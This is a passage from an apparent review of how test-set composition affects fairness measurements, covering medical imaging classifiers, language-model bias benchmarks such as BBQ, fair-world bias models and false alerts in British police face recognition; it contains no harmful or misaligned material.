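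Gupta and colleagues say that matching lets them attribute differences in AUROC to the model rather than to prevalence. However, AUROC within a group doesn't depend on prevalence, so matching helps only if it also makes the patients more alike in other ways. Groups can also have the same AUROC but different error rates, which is the problem that started the dispute. On the original MIMIC-CXR scans in Glocker and colleagues' study, the "no finding" AUROC was 0.85 for both White and Black patients, but the model wrongly cleared 19% of sick White patients and 25% of sick Black patients.

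The choice of measure may also explain why two studies seem to disagree. Yang and colleagues found that models whose features revealed more about patients' demographics had larger gaps in error rates, with a correlation of 0.82 for "no finding" and age. Gupta and colleagues found no such link, and the version of their model that revealed least about race had some of the largest gaps. If a model uses a demographic trait to raise or lower the scores of a whole group, the group's error rates at a shared threshold change but its AUROC stays the same, so Yang and colleagues would detect the effect by comparing error rates, while Gupta and colleagues would miss it by comparing AUROC.

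Rare diseases may have too few patients to match. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examined which groups' rare findings models miss, and kept each collection's own test set. In VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, the 1,500 test images include only 56 positive cases across the five rarest labels, with 3 to 19 per label. Dividing three cases by sex and age would leave some groups with none, and resampling would only repeat the same few images.

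Another way to investigate a gap's cause is to change the model while keeping the same patients. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used 3,000 held-out patients at a time to test classifiers built on existing foundation models, keeping the original mix of patients instead of matching them. They then removed the information about sex, race and age that a simple linear classifier could extract from the CheXpert features, and repeated the test. The gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups shrank. The patients' ages and illnesses had not changed, so this part of the gap must have depended on the features the classifiers used. Askari and Golnari used data from the test patients to work out what to remove, so the experiment was a diagnostic exercise and not a ready-made remedy.

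## Balanced text benchmarks for language models

To test language models for bias, some researchers rebalance real text, and many others write artificial questions in which every group appears equally often.

### One occupation classifier on three test sets

In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov tested one model on real text with different mixes of women and men. The task was to classify biographies from the Bias in Bios collection into 28 occupations. Women make up 93% of the dietitians and 91% of the nurses in the collection, but only 15% of the surgeons and 10% of the rappers.

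The model was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained on the unbalanced biographies. Orgad and Belinkov used the original test set and two others with as many women as men in every occupation, one subsampled by dropping biographies and the other oversampled by repeating them.

They calculated nine measures. Six are based on the gaps between women and men within each occupation in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision (positive predictive value). For each rate, they added up the sizes of the 28 gaps and calculated the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation in the training data. A positive correlation means that women's rates, relative to men's, are higher in mostly female occupations.

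The other three measures compare whole distributions, and zero means no difference:

- Independence compares the occupations that the model predicts for women and men, which is demographic parity of predictions with more than two possible outcomes.
- Separation compares the predictions for women and men who have the same true occupation, as equalised odds does.
- Sufficiency compares the true occupations of women and men for whom the model predicts the same one.

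| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| True positive rate, sum of gaps | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| False positive rate, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| False positive rate, sum of gaps | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Precision, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision, sum of gaps | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
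| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The true and false positive rates hardly change, because the sampling took place within each gender and occupation. On all three test sets, the gap in true positive rates averages about eight percentage points per occupation.

The correlation for precision reverses when the test set is balanced. In mostly female occupations, the model's predictions are more often right for women than for men on the original test set, but more often right for men on both balanced sets.

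In a made-up example, a test set has 900 female nurses, 100 male nurses, and 5,000 women and 5,000 men with other jobs. A model recognises 90% of the female nurses and 80% of the male nurses. It also mistakes 1% of the other women and 0.2% of the other men for nurses.

| Nurses in the test set | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 900 women, 100 men | 810 of 860 (94%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |
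| Subsampled: 100 women, 100 men | 90 of 140 (64%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| Oversampled: 900 women, 900 men | 810 of 860 (94%) | 720 of 730 (99%) |

The model labels women as nurses too readily in all three cases. On the original set, so many of the women are nurses that these mistakes barely lower its precision. Orgad and Belinkov give the same explanation for their result.

### Their case for balance

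Orgad and Belinkov conclude that balanced test sets are preferable. They reason that many fairness measures depend on the make-up of the whole test set, so a test of a model's bias should use data that is as unbiased as possible.

Balancing the test set works well for separating the model's errors from existing differences between women's and men's occupations, because only errors can raise the independence score above zero on a balanced set.

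A recruiter who uses the model to find nurses instead needs to know how likely a person labeled a nurse is to be one. If the candidates resemble the original test set in the made-up example, the label is more likely to be correct for a woman than for a man. Both balanced sets show the opposite. This is the usual argument for representative test data, although the original biographies are representative only if the recruiter's candidates have a similar mix of genders and occupations.

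The original test set was enough to discover that the model over-assigns women to mostly female jobs, since the correlation for false positive rates was already 0.61 before balancing.

More than one test set can also be "as unbiased as possible". Subsampling removes about four-fifths of the nurses, while oversampling nearly doubles their number. The number of poets, 49% of whom are women, hardly changes either way. The two balanced sets therefore contain very different mixes of occupations, and subsampling leaves few examples of the most skewed ones. This may be why sufficiency falls to 0.74 on one set and rises to 9.15 on the other.

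The tenfold fall in separation is harder to explain, because separation compares people with the same occupation. Orgad and Belinkov compare each gender with both genders pooled, which makes the result depend on the gender mix, but a rough calculation suggests that the mix would account for only about a twofold fall.

Their advice to report several measures is easier to accept. They reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that those testing models on actual tasks typically used three measures or fewer. Reporting only the correlation for precision could lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on the test set.

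### Questions with swapped groups

Other benchmarks are balanced from the start. Their makers write a template, which is a sentence or question with a blank, and fill the blank with different names or group labels. A widely used example is *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a multiple-choice test of whether models rely on stereotypes.

In one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to speak to their teacher. The model must choose who is bad at maths from the girl, the boy and an answer such as "not known". The text gives no evidence either way, so "not known" is correct. A longer version adds that one child found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing, so the child who was afraid of failing becomes the correct answer.

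Parrish and colleagues also ask who is good at maths, in case a model tends to answer "the girl" whatever the question. They then swap the children's roles and the order in which the text mentions them. From 325 templates they produced 58,492 questions about nine kinds of trait, including age, religion and disability, and about two combinations of traits.

In the longer versions of BBQ's questions, the right answer fits the stereotype exactly half the time. For example, the girl struggles with maths as often as the boy does. BBQ is therefore outcome-balanced as well as group-balanced, and a model that always follows the stereotype gets half of these questions right.

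Parrish and colleagues measure bias by taking the share of answers that fit the stereotype, leaving out "not known" answers, and rescaling it to run from −100% to 100%. For questions that don't give enough information to answer, they multiply the result by the share of questions the model got wrong. For example, a model might answer 100 such questions with 60 "not known", 30 stereotyped answers and 10 that go against the stereotype. Three-quarters of its 40 guesses fit the stereotype, which rescales to 50%. Multiplying by the 40% it got wrong gives a bias score of 20%.

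This design keeps the rest of the text the same, so if a model's answers change consistently when the girl and boy swap places, the swap caused the change. *SocioEval* (2026) gives this control as its reason for using templates to test for social class bias. Real biographies of women and men differ in many ways besides gender, so a gap in a model's results between them could have many causes.

The effect may still depend on which word the tester swaps. Two of the larger models that Parrish and colleagues tested showed more gender bias when the templates used first names than when they used labels such as "man" and "woman". The researchers chose names strongly associated with one group and warn that names are a very imperfect proxy for race and gender.

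Templates also leave out most of what determines how a model treats its users. BBQ varies the people described in its questions, but every question is written in the researchers' English. A model could score well on BBQ and still respond worse to people who write in another dialect.

The number of templates on a topic also doesn't reflect how often users ask about it. Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers to 20% of questions about job skills and 2% of questions about religion. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its average rate is 11%. If 95% of the questions users ask a recruitment service built on the model are about job skills and the rest are about religion, they will get stereotyped answers about 19% of the time.

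Stereotypes also vary from country to country. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version of the BBQ benchmark for Bangladesh, cites a Korean project which found that a machine translation of BBQ measured bias differently from a version adapted to Korean society.

Parrish and colleagues say that a low score does not prove that a model is unbiased. Each category has only 25 to 50 templates, all of them about biases in English-speaking American settings. An average score near zero can also hide strong biases in opposite directions.

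### Benchmark make-up and population shares

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the contents of several benchmarks with population figures. One was CrowS-Pairs, which contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that crowdworkers wrote about American stereotypes. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical but mention different groups, and the benchmark tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped one.

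| | Share of CrowS-Pairs | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.1% | 13.6% |
| White | 44.3% | 58.9% |
| Hispanic | 5.3% | 19.1% |
| Women | 44.9% | 48.8% |
| Men | 55.1% | 51.2% |
| Disabled | 50.0% | 22.1% |
| Born abroad | 50.0% | 14.1% |
| Not straight | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ d log(d / p), where d is a group's share of the dataset and p its share of the population. The divergence, which is zero when the shares match, is 0.003 for gender and 0.27 for race.

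The racial mix of the items matters when scores are averaged across groups. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 90% of the items about Hispanic people and in 50% of the others, where 50% means no preference. If 5.3% of the racial items are about Hispanic people, the model's overall score is 52%, which looks nearly neutral. If the items match their population share of 19.1%, the score is 58%. That is still far below the 90% that disaggregated evaluation, which scores each group separately, would show for Hispanic people.

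The 50% figures are less worrying than Zhang and colleagues suggest. A pair that contrasts a disabled person with a non-disabled person has to mention both, so each makes up half of the mentions. Matching the population would not make the items resemble what people ask a language model either, because a group's share of the population is not its share of requests.

Zhang and colleagues found that other benchmarks deliberately depart from real proportions. WinoBias tests whether models use gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. It gives each of its 40 occupations 2.5% of the sentences, although teachers hold 6.9% of the jobs in the reference data. GAP uses real sentences from Wikipedia for a similar task. It raises the share of female pronouns from about a quarter, as in Wikipedia biographies, to about half.

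Some of the survey's numbers are wrong or poorly defined. It gives GAP a divergence of 3.85 from Wikipedia's mix of pronouns, but even an all-female dataset would diverge by only 1.4 from a 25–75 split. It also says that religion "should" make up 30.5% of StereoSet, another collection of stereotypes, compared with gender's 24.6%. Everyone has both a gender and some position on religion, so population figures can't determine how many items each topic deserves.

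### Short tests and realistic requests

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a short template test predicts bias in longer, more realistic writing. The test gave each model an occupation followed by the word "is" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a male word, such as "he", or a female one, such as "she". It covered 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male.

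They then asked the models for three kinds of text about people in the same occupations: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers, and short passages for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts of each kind per occupation. The researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns and scored both the short test and the longer texts on three measures:

- Neutrality is the average gap between the male and female shares, whichever is larger. If 24 of 30 stories about nurses are about women, the gap for nurses is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
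- Skew keeps the direction of each gap, so a male lead in one occupation can cancel a female lead in another.
- Stereotype is the share of texts that match the majority gender in the occupation minus the share that do not.

The table shows how closely the models' ranking on the short test matched their ranking on each realistic task. A correlation of 1 means the rankings were identical, and −1 means they were reversed.

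| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The short test did not identify the least biased model in any of the nine comparisons. Results on one realistic task were also poor predictors of results on another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A developer who tests a model on bedtime stories therefore can't assume the result applies to language exercises.

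The experiment is too small to show that short tests are useless. It covered nine models, but the researchers couldn't run the short test on GPT-4 or Mixtral. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Someone choosing at random would also have about a one-in-four chance of missing the least biased model all nine times. The seven models were different sizes of Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM, which are now old.

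The short test inserts occupations and looks for gendered words, while BBQ inserts groups and looks for stereotyped answers. Lum and colleagues did not measure whether BBQ scores predict bias in longer texts, though they doubt that many users ask a model to guess whether an unknown girl or boy is better at maths. They wrote the realistic prompts themselves and recommend that later studies use records of real conversations, such as the WildChat collection.

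*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cannot capture the complexity of real conversations, and introduces a method for generating realistic open-ended questions. Because these questions are designed to provoke biased behaviour, they would not show how often ordinary users encounter it.

Recent work suggests that changing a template's wording often affects the size of a measured bias more than its direction. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studied how clearly models' internal representations separate pairs of sentences about different groups. Natural paraphrases of the templates reduced gender separation in Qwen2.5-7B from 8.3 to 2.8 and age separation in GPT-2 Small from 18.8 to 7.6, but the groups were still almost perfectly distinguishable. These results concern internal representations, which may not affect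 the models' answers.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested models that score the answers of other language models during training. Adding an instruction that matched the task raised five models' scores on a set of ethical comparisons from 42–59% to 69–79%. On StereoSet, the gender, race and profession biases that were clear to begin with stayed in the same direction.

*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) found a similar problem when OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated places on subjective topics, including intelligence. The model's bias score was close to zero because nearly all its ratings were close to 5 on a scale of 0 to 9.9. Yet under almost every prompt wording, it tended to give lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality.

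Rewording the questions mainly changed how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. When the researchers identified places by their coordinates and reversed the rating scale, its refusal rate on questions about intelligence rose from 10% to 61%. If a model refuses more questions about one group than another and the tester drops those questions, the remaining questions are no longer balanced.

### When identical treatment is the mistake

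Swapping one demographic group for another is a good test of fairness only if the right answer should stay the same. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating groups identically. Identical treatment is sometimes a mistake. American law, for instance, allows a shop that bans headwear to turn away a job applicant for wearing a baseball cap, but generally requires it to accommodate a hijab.

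Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four benchmarks test facts, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation. The other four test value judgements, such as which groups should benefit from affirmative action.

Difference awareness measures how often a model chooses the right group when a question requires a distinction between groups. Contextual awareness measures how often the distinctions a model makes are correct. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions that require a distinction and 1,000 that don't. A model that chooses the right group in 700 of the first set, wrongly favours a group in 300 of the second, and makes no other distinctions would score 70% on both measures. A model that always treats groups the same would score zero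 on difference awareness, though it would pass any test that rewards identical treatment.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on BBQ and another established fairness test, but rarely above 0.75 on the study's new measures. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation then said that neither sex was.

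*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual benchmarks because a model may fail them simply by not knowing the facts. The benchmarks based on value judgements avoid some of that problem but are open to dispute, since someone who opposes affirmative action would reject some of the "correct" answers. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

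The even split between the two kinds of question also affects contextual awareness, which is a form of precision and so depends on how often a distinction is needed. If only one question in ten required a distinction, the model in the example would still have a difference awareness of 70%, but its contextual awareness would fall from 70% to 21%, meaning that most of the distinctions it made would be unjustified.

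## Testing against a fair world or the existing one

The strongest argument against representative test sets is that they can match the target population exactly and still contain wrong answers. Recorded outcomes often reflect past decisions, and if those decisions were discriminatory, a model that repeats them will score well.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. Managers hire all the qualified men but only 30 of the qualified women, and a developer uses these decisions as test labels. A model that repeats every decision is 100% accurate and passes equalised odds, because it makes no errors in either group. A model that selects all 100 qualified people is only 90% accurate, because the 20 qualified women whom the managers rejected count as errors. It also fails equalised odds, with a false positive rate of 29% for women and zero for men.

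*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives two real cases of biased data. A widely used American healthcare algorithm treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less money had historically gone to Black patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same risk score. This is label bias, in which the recorded outcomes are wrong. In the other case, a Dutch system for choosing which childcare benefit recipients to audit led to false fraud accusations against thousands of parents. Its data relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have been more likely to report foreigners than Dutch citizens for the same offence. That would be selection bias, in which the data contain an unrepresentative set of people.

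### The Fair World Framework

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the traits a decision should depend on, such as ability, from measurable stand-ins, such as exam scores. They describe two assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are accurate. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups have essentially the same traits, so any gap between their measurements is an error. This second assumption can also mean that groups differ but decisions should treat them as equal because the cause, such as poor local schools, is outside people's control.

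Favier and colleagues built their Fair World Framework on this work. They assume a fair world that nobody can observe and a biasing process that distorts it into the available data. Under the framework, a good model is one that would be accurate in the fair world. Using the framework requires assuming what fairness looks like in that world and which kind of bias produced the data.

Label bias changes the outcomes but not the people. Let p be a group's true base rate, k the share of true positives that the records get right, and f the share of true negatives that they wrongly mark as positive. Then

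recorded base rate = k × p + f × (1 − p).

The selection rate for the women who applied is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.30. Label bias in a test set can't change a model's selection rate, because the rate doesn't depend on the test labels. The model that copies the managers will select 50% of men and 30% of women, and this gap is visible even though the model's accuracy looks perfect.

Selection bias changes who is in the data. Let δ be the chance that a positive case enters the data divided by the chance that a negative case does. Then

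recorded odds = δ × true odds.

If half of the unqualified women don't apply, δ is 2, the odds rise from 1 to 2, and 67% of the female applicants are qualified. A perfect model would select 67% of women and 50% of men. It would fail demographic parity on these applicants but satisfy it in a fair world where everyone applied.

Outcome balancing can undo this kind of distortion. Favier and colleagues show that Kamiran and Calders's weights reverse a selection bias that depends only on group and outcome, provided that the groups' true base rates are equal and the overall base rate in the data is correct. Under those conditions, an outcome-balanced test set accurately represents the fair world. The weights cannot fix label bias, because reweighting an example does not correct its label.

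### When fairness and accuracy improve together

Many studies have found that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan argued that this trade-off can arise because researchers measure accuracy against biased labels. They generated artificial data in which group membership was unrelated to the true label, then corrupted a growing share of the labels and trained several classifiers on the result. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one when measured against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the true labels, and this advantage grew as label bias increased.

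Wick and colleagues repeated the experiment with COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending from one Florida county. They treated the recorded outcomes as the truth and added label bias to them. Because base rates in COMPAS differ between groups, they also subsampled the test data to make the rates equal. On this outcome-balanced test set, fairness and accuracy improved together. On a test set with the original base rates, enforcing equal selection rates lowered accuracy when they had added little label bias and raised it only when they had added a lot. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the groups are equal, and Wick and colleagues say their conclusions may not apply where that assumption fails.

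Another experiment added selection bias to the training data but not the test data. An ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. Two methods that enforced parity using the skewed training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A fourth classifier enforced parity using unlabelled data without selection bias, and its selection rates for the two groups stayed nearly equal.

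Reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, were enthusiastic about its ideas but dissatisfied with its technical contribution and experiments.

### Student records with added bias

In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) ran a larger experiment with real student records. They chose datasets with small gaps between the sexes and assumed that every student had received the result they deserved. The Student dataset covers a Portuguese course, and the two OULAD datasets cover online courses in science and social science.

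| Dataset | Students | Male | Passed | Male pass rate minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | 40.9% | 84.6% | −5.7 points |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | 50.0% | 81.2% | 0 |
| OULADstem | 7,040 | 81.7% | 48.2% | −2.5 points |
| OULADsocial | 7,632 | 11.6% | 48.7% | −2.6 points |

Legast and colleagues treated male students as the disadvantaged group and added one kind of bias at a time, at ten levels of intensity:

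- Label bias lowers male students' scores, adds some random noise and applies the pass mark again. If grades run from 0 to 20, an intensity of 0.3 takes three points off each boy's grade. Ignoring the noise, a boy who earned 12 would drop to 9 and fail.
- Random selection removes male students at random.
- Self-selection also removes male students, but is more likely to remove those with low scores. Legast and colleagues compare this to women with weaker qualifications being less likely than similar men to apply for jobs in male-dominated fields.
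- Malicious selection removes male students who passed and female students who failed.

The researchers trained neural networks, decision trees and random forests on the biased data, with and without eight methods of reducing bias. They divided each dataset into ten parts for label bias or five for selection bias, and used each part in turn as the test set. This let them score every model on both the original version of its test set and a version with the added bias.

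### How each bias distorts the scores

Two of the five measures concern individuals. Consistency measures whether similar students get the same prediction. The generalised entropy index measures how unevenly the model benefits individuals, based on their predictions and labels. The table shows how scores on the biased test sets differed from those on the original ones.

| Measure | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
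|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | No change | Model looks fairer than it is | Model looks less fair than it is |
| Equalised odds | Distorted | Smaller distortion | Smaller distortion |
| Accuracy | Distorted | Distorted | Distorted |
| Consistency | No change | Smaller distortion | Smaller distortion |
| Entropy index | Model looks fairer than it is | Distorted | Distorted |

As in the hiring example, label bias can make a model that repeats the bias score better on accuracy and equalised odds, and a model that corrects it score worse. Random selection had a negligible impact, as one would expect, because it doesn't change the mix of outcomes within a group.

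A simple example shows the effect of self-selection. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are qualified for a job. A model selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified men, but only 60% of qualified and 10% of unqualified women. If everyone applied, it would select 50% of men and 35% of women, a disparate impact ratio of 0.70. If half of the unqualified women don't apply, the model selects 43% of the women who do. The ratio rises to 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the model still rejects 40% of qualified women and only 20% of qualified men.

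Malicious selection can make a perfect model look very unfair. If half of the qualified women and half of the unqualified men are missing from the test set, the model selects 33% of the women and 67% of the men.

The choice of test set also changed which methods looked best. With label bias in OULADstem, the two methods that did best on the original test data looked poor on the biased version. Three others looked good on the biased version but lost a lot of accuracy on the original. With selection bias, a selection-rate gap near zero on the biased test set indicated an unfair model. The table summarises how the methods performed on the original data.

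| Method | What it does | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights training records to equalise base rates | Mostly helped | Helped | Helped |
| Massaging | Changes borderline training labels to equalise base rates | Mostly helped | Harmed | Harmed |
| Unawareness | Leaves sex out of the training data | Mostly helped | Helped | Helped |
| Equalised odds | Changes some predictions to equalise error rates | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
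| Calibrated equalised odds | Gives some people their group's average score | Did not help | Harmed | Did not help |
| Reject option for selection rates | Changes uncertain predictions to equalise selection rates | Helped most at moderate and high levels | Harmed | Harmed |
| Reject option for error rates (two versions) | Changes uncertain predictions to narrow gaps in error rates | Mixed, but often fairer | Mixed | Harmed |

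Several methods improved fairness and accuracy together, as Wick and colleagues had predicted. This is less surprising given that the original datasets have almost equal base rates, so a perfect model would also have almost equal selection rates.

Selection bias distorted testing more than training. It often did little damage to the models, especially when datasets were large and features were informative. Legast and colleagues therefore support an earlier proposal to save scarce, high-quality data on a disadvantaged group for testing.

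The experiment's weakest point is the claim that the original data are fair. Girls in Student passed more often than boys, and the researchers made StudentBalanced by removing 117 of the girls who had passed, about a third of them. If the girls had earned their higher pass rate, balancing distorted the data. Student is also small. Only about 50 boys failed, so a tenth of the data contains about five of them, too few to measure a false positive rate well.

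*ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar reversal on a school dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Methods that balanced fairness and accuracy better on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

### Three explanations for one gap

Researchers can create a fair world in an experiment, but an auditor with real records has to justify assuming one. At the second clinic, half of group A and a quarter of group B have a recorded sleep disorder. The model refers 80% of recorded cases and 10% of other patients in both groups, so it refers 45% of group A and 27.5% of group B overall. Whether this gap is a problem depends on why the recorded rates differ.

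The gap may be a recording error. Suppose the disorder is equally common in both groups, but doctors missed half of the 500 cases in group B. If the model has learned to treat the missed cases as healthy, it refers 200 of the 250 recorded cases and 25 of the 250 missed ones, so it overlooks 55% of sick people in group B, compared with 20% in group A. A test set that matches the records still shows equal error rates. Balancing the recorded outcomes also equalises the referral rates, which removes the last sign of the problem. To detect it, the auditor needs the same patients to be diagnosed again, as with the mislabelled X-rays.

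The gap may instead be real but unjust. Suppose housing discrimination forced group A to live beside a polluted road, and the pollution causes the disorder. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) call such unequal conditions "life's bias", as distinct from measurement bias. The sick people in group A still need a specialist, so the clinic should test the model on its patients' real outcomes. A second test set with a base rate of 25% in both groups would show what the model might do if the pollution were gone. The model would refer 27.5% of each group, provided the disorder still looked the same in those who had it.

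The gap may instead be a real difference in need, for example because group A is older and the disorder becomes more common with age. A test set with equal base rates would then represent neither the clinic's patients nor a world that anyone is trying to bring about. Equal error rates may also be the wrong standard. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model can perform differently across groups when their data differ. For instance, if older patients have more severe symptoms, their cases may be easier to detect.

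| Explanation | True base rates, A and B | Sick patients missed, A and B | Suitable test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors missed cases in group B | 50% and 50% | 20% and 55% | The same patients with new diagnoses |
| Pollution made group A sicker | 50% and 25% | 20% and 20% | Real outcomes, plus a version with 25% in both groups |
| Group A is older | 50% and 25% | 20% and 20% | Real outcomes |

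An auditor can check for a recording error by re-examining some of the group B patients recorded as healthy. If doctors missed half the cases, about a third of these patients will turn out to be sick.

The truth may also lie between "we're all equal" and "what you see is what you get". Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, consider both unlikely to hold exactly and propose asking whether the gap in a model's predictions is larger than the gap in the true trait. The clinic's referral gap is 17.5 points, so it is too large by this standard if group B's true base rate is between 32.5% and 67.5%. The true rate would be 32.5% if one in every ten group B patients recorded as healthy were a missed case.

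Data can sometimes rule out a proposed fair world. Favier and colleagues give a made-up example in which 71% of men and 27% of women get a positive outcome. Every man with a doctorate succeeds and every man with only a bachelor's degree fails, so random label errors can't have affected the men much, and their true rate must be about 71%. Two-thirds of women with doctorates succeed, so label errors can have hidden at most a third of women's positive outcomes, and their true rate is at most 41%. Random label errors therefore can't explain the whole gap. But when the data are consistent with a fair world, they are usually consistent with many, and choosing between them requires outside evidence or assumptions.

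Knowing the cause of a gap doesn't settle what a fair decision is either. Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to show that parity can be wrong even when the gap comes from injustice or measurement error, and can be right when it comes from something else. Friedler and colleagues describe a university that wants admissions to be a social equaliser, so it might admit applicants from different class backgrounds at similar rates. A clinic has no such reason to equalise referral rates between districts if that means referring fewer sick people from a polluted one.

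### Distance from an ideal and effects on people now

Much of the case against representative test sets concerns their labels. The hiring records have the right mix of applicants but label them wrongly, and an auditor can correct the labels without changing the mix. Selection bias can also be a reason to make a test set more representative, if the data leaves out people the model will be used on.

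The two approaches conflict when unfairness has shaped the target population. An employer whose job advert discourages some women will use its model on the women who still apply. In the self-selection example, the model will select 43% of them, as the supposedly biased test set correctly predicts. The fair-world figure of 35% is the share of women the model would select if women were as willing to apply as men, which is useful to an employer that plans to change its advert.

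## From test error rates to errors in police face recognition

Software can have the same error rate for two groups on a balanced test set and still make very different numbers of errors on them in use, because it doesn't check them equally often. Live face recognition by British police is an example. Cameras film people walking down a street, and software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. If the similarity score between a face and a photograph is above a chosen threshold, the system alerts an officer. The alert is false if the person isn't on the watchlist.

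### How many people the cameras scan

The number of false alerts in a group is roughly

false alerts = number of scans × false alert rate.

If the false alert rate is 1 in 10,000 for everyone and the cameras scan 100,000 faces, about 10 people will trigger false alerts. A group that makes up 40% of passers-by will receive about 4 of them, and a group that makes up 5% will receive about 0.5. The first group receives eight times as many false alerts as the second, although everyone has the same risk at each scan.

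Totals can also hide an unequal risk. If the software's false alert rate were three times as high for the smaller group, that group would still receive only 1.5 false alerts, fewer than the larger group's 4.

A person's yearly risk of being misidentified depends on how often they pass the cameras. Garbett (2026) reports in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that police use the cameras disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian or Mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average. If people in one group pass the cameras six times a year and people in another pass twice, the first group's yearly risk is three times as high, even if the error rate per scan is the same for both. A test in which everyone makes the same number of passes can't reveal this difference.

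### Thresholds and watchlists

The false alert rate depends on the threshold and the length of the watchlist as well as the software. Raising the threshold lowers the rate, but the system then misses more of the people on the watchlist. A longer watchlist raises the rate, just as a larger gallery does. As long as false alerts are rare, the rate grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

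The make-up of the watchlist also affects false alert rates, because software tends to confuse people of the same ethnicity and sex. Suppose it falsely matches a face to a photograph from the same group once in 10 million comparisons, and to one from the other group once in 100 million. If the watchlist has 5,000 photographs from each of two groups, A and B, a face from either group has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of triggering a false alert. If it has 8,000 photographs from group A and 2,000 from group B, the chance is about 1 in 1,200 for a face from group A and 1 in 3,600 for one from group B. The software is equally accurate for both groups and would pass a balanced test, but in use group A's false alert rate is nearly three times group B's.

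### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The main evidence on the British systems comes from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NeoFace, the software that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police were using.

In July and August 2022, 405 people walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and the youngest were police cadets. They included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 White people. The laboratory later ran the recorded video against about 178,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 of each sex from each of these ethnic groups. Any match between a participant and one of these photographs was a false alert. Mansfield ignored matches involving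 the public, since nobody knew which were correct.

This watchlist was about 20 times as long as any the police had used. Mansfield wanted enough false alerts to compare groups, then scaled the rates down to estimate those for a shorter list. The laboratory added the participants' own photographs to the list for a separate measure of how often the system recognised people who were on it.

| Threshold | Participants recognised | False alerts in 4,000 passes | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
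|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | about 19 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | about 46 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

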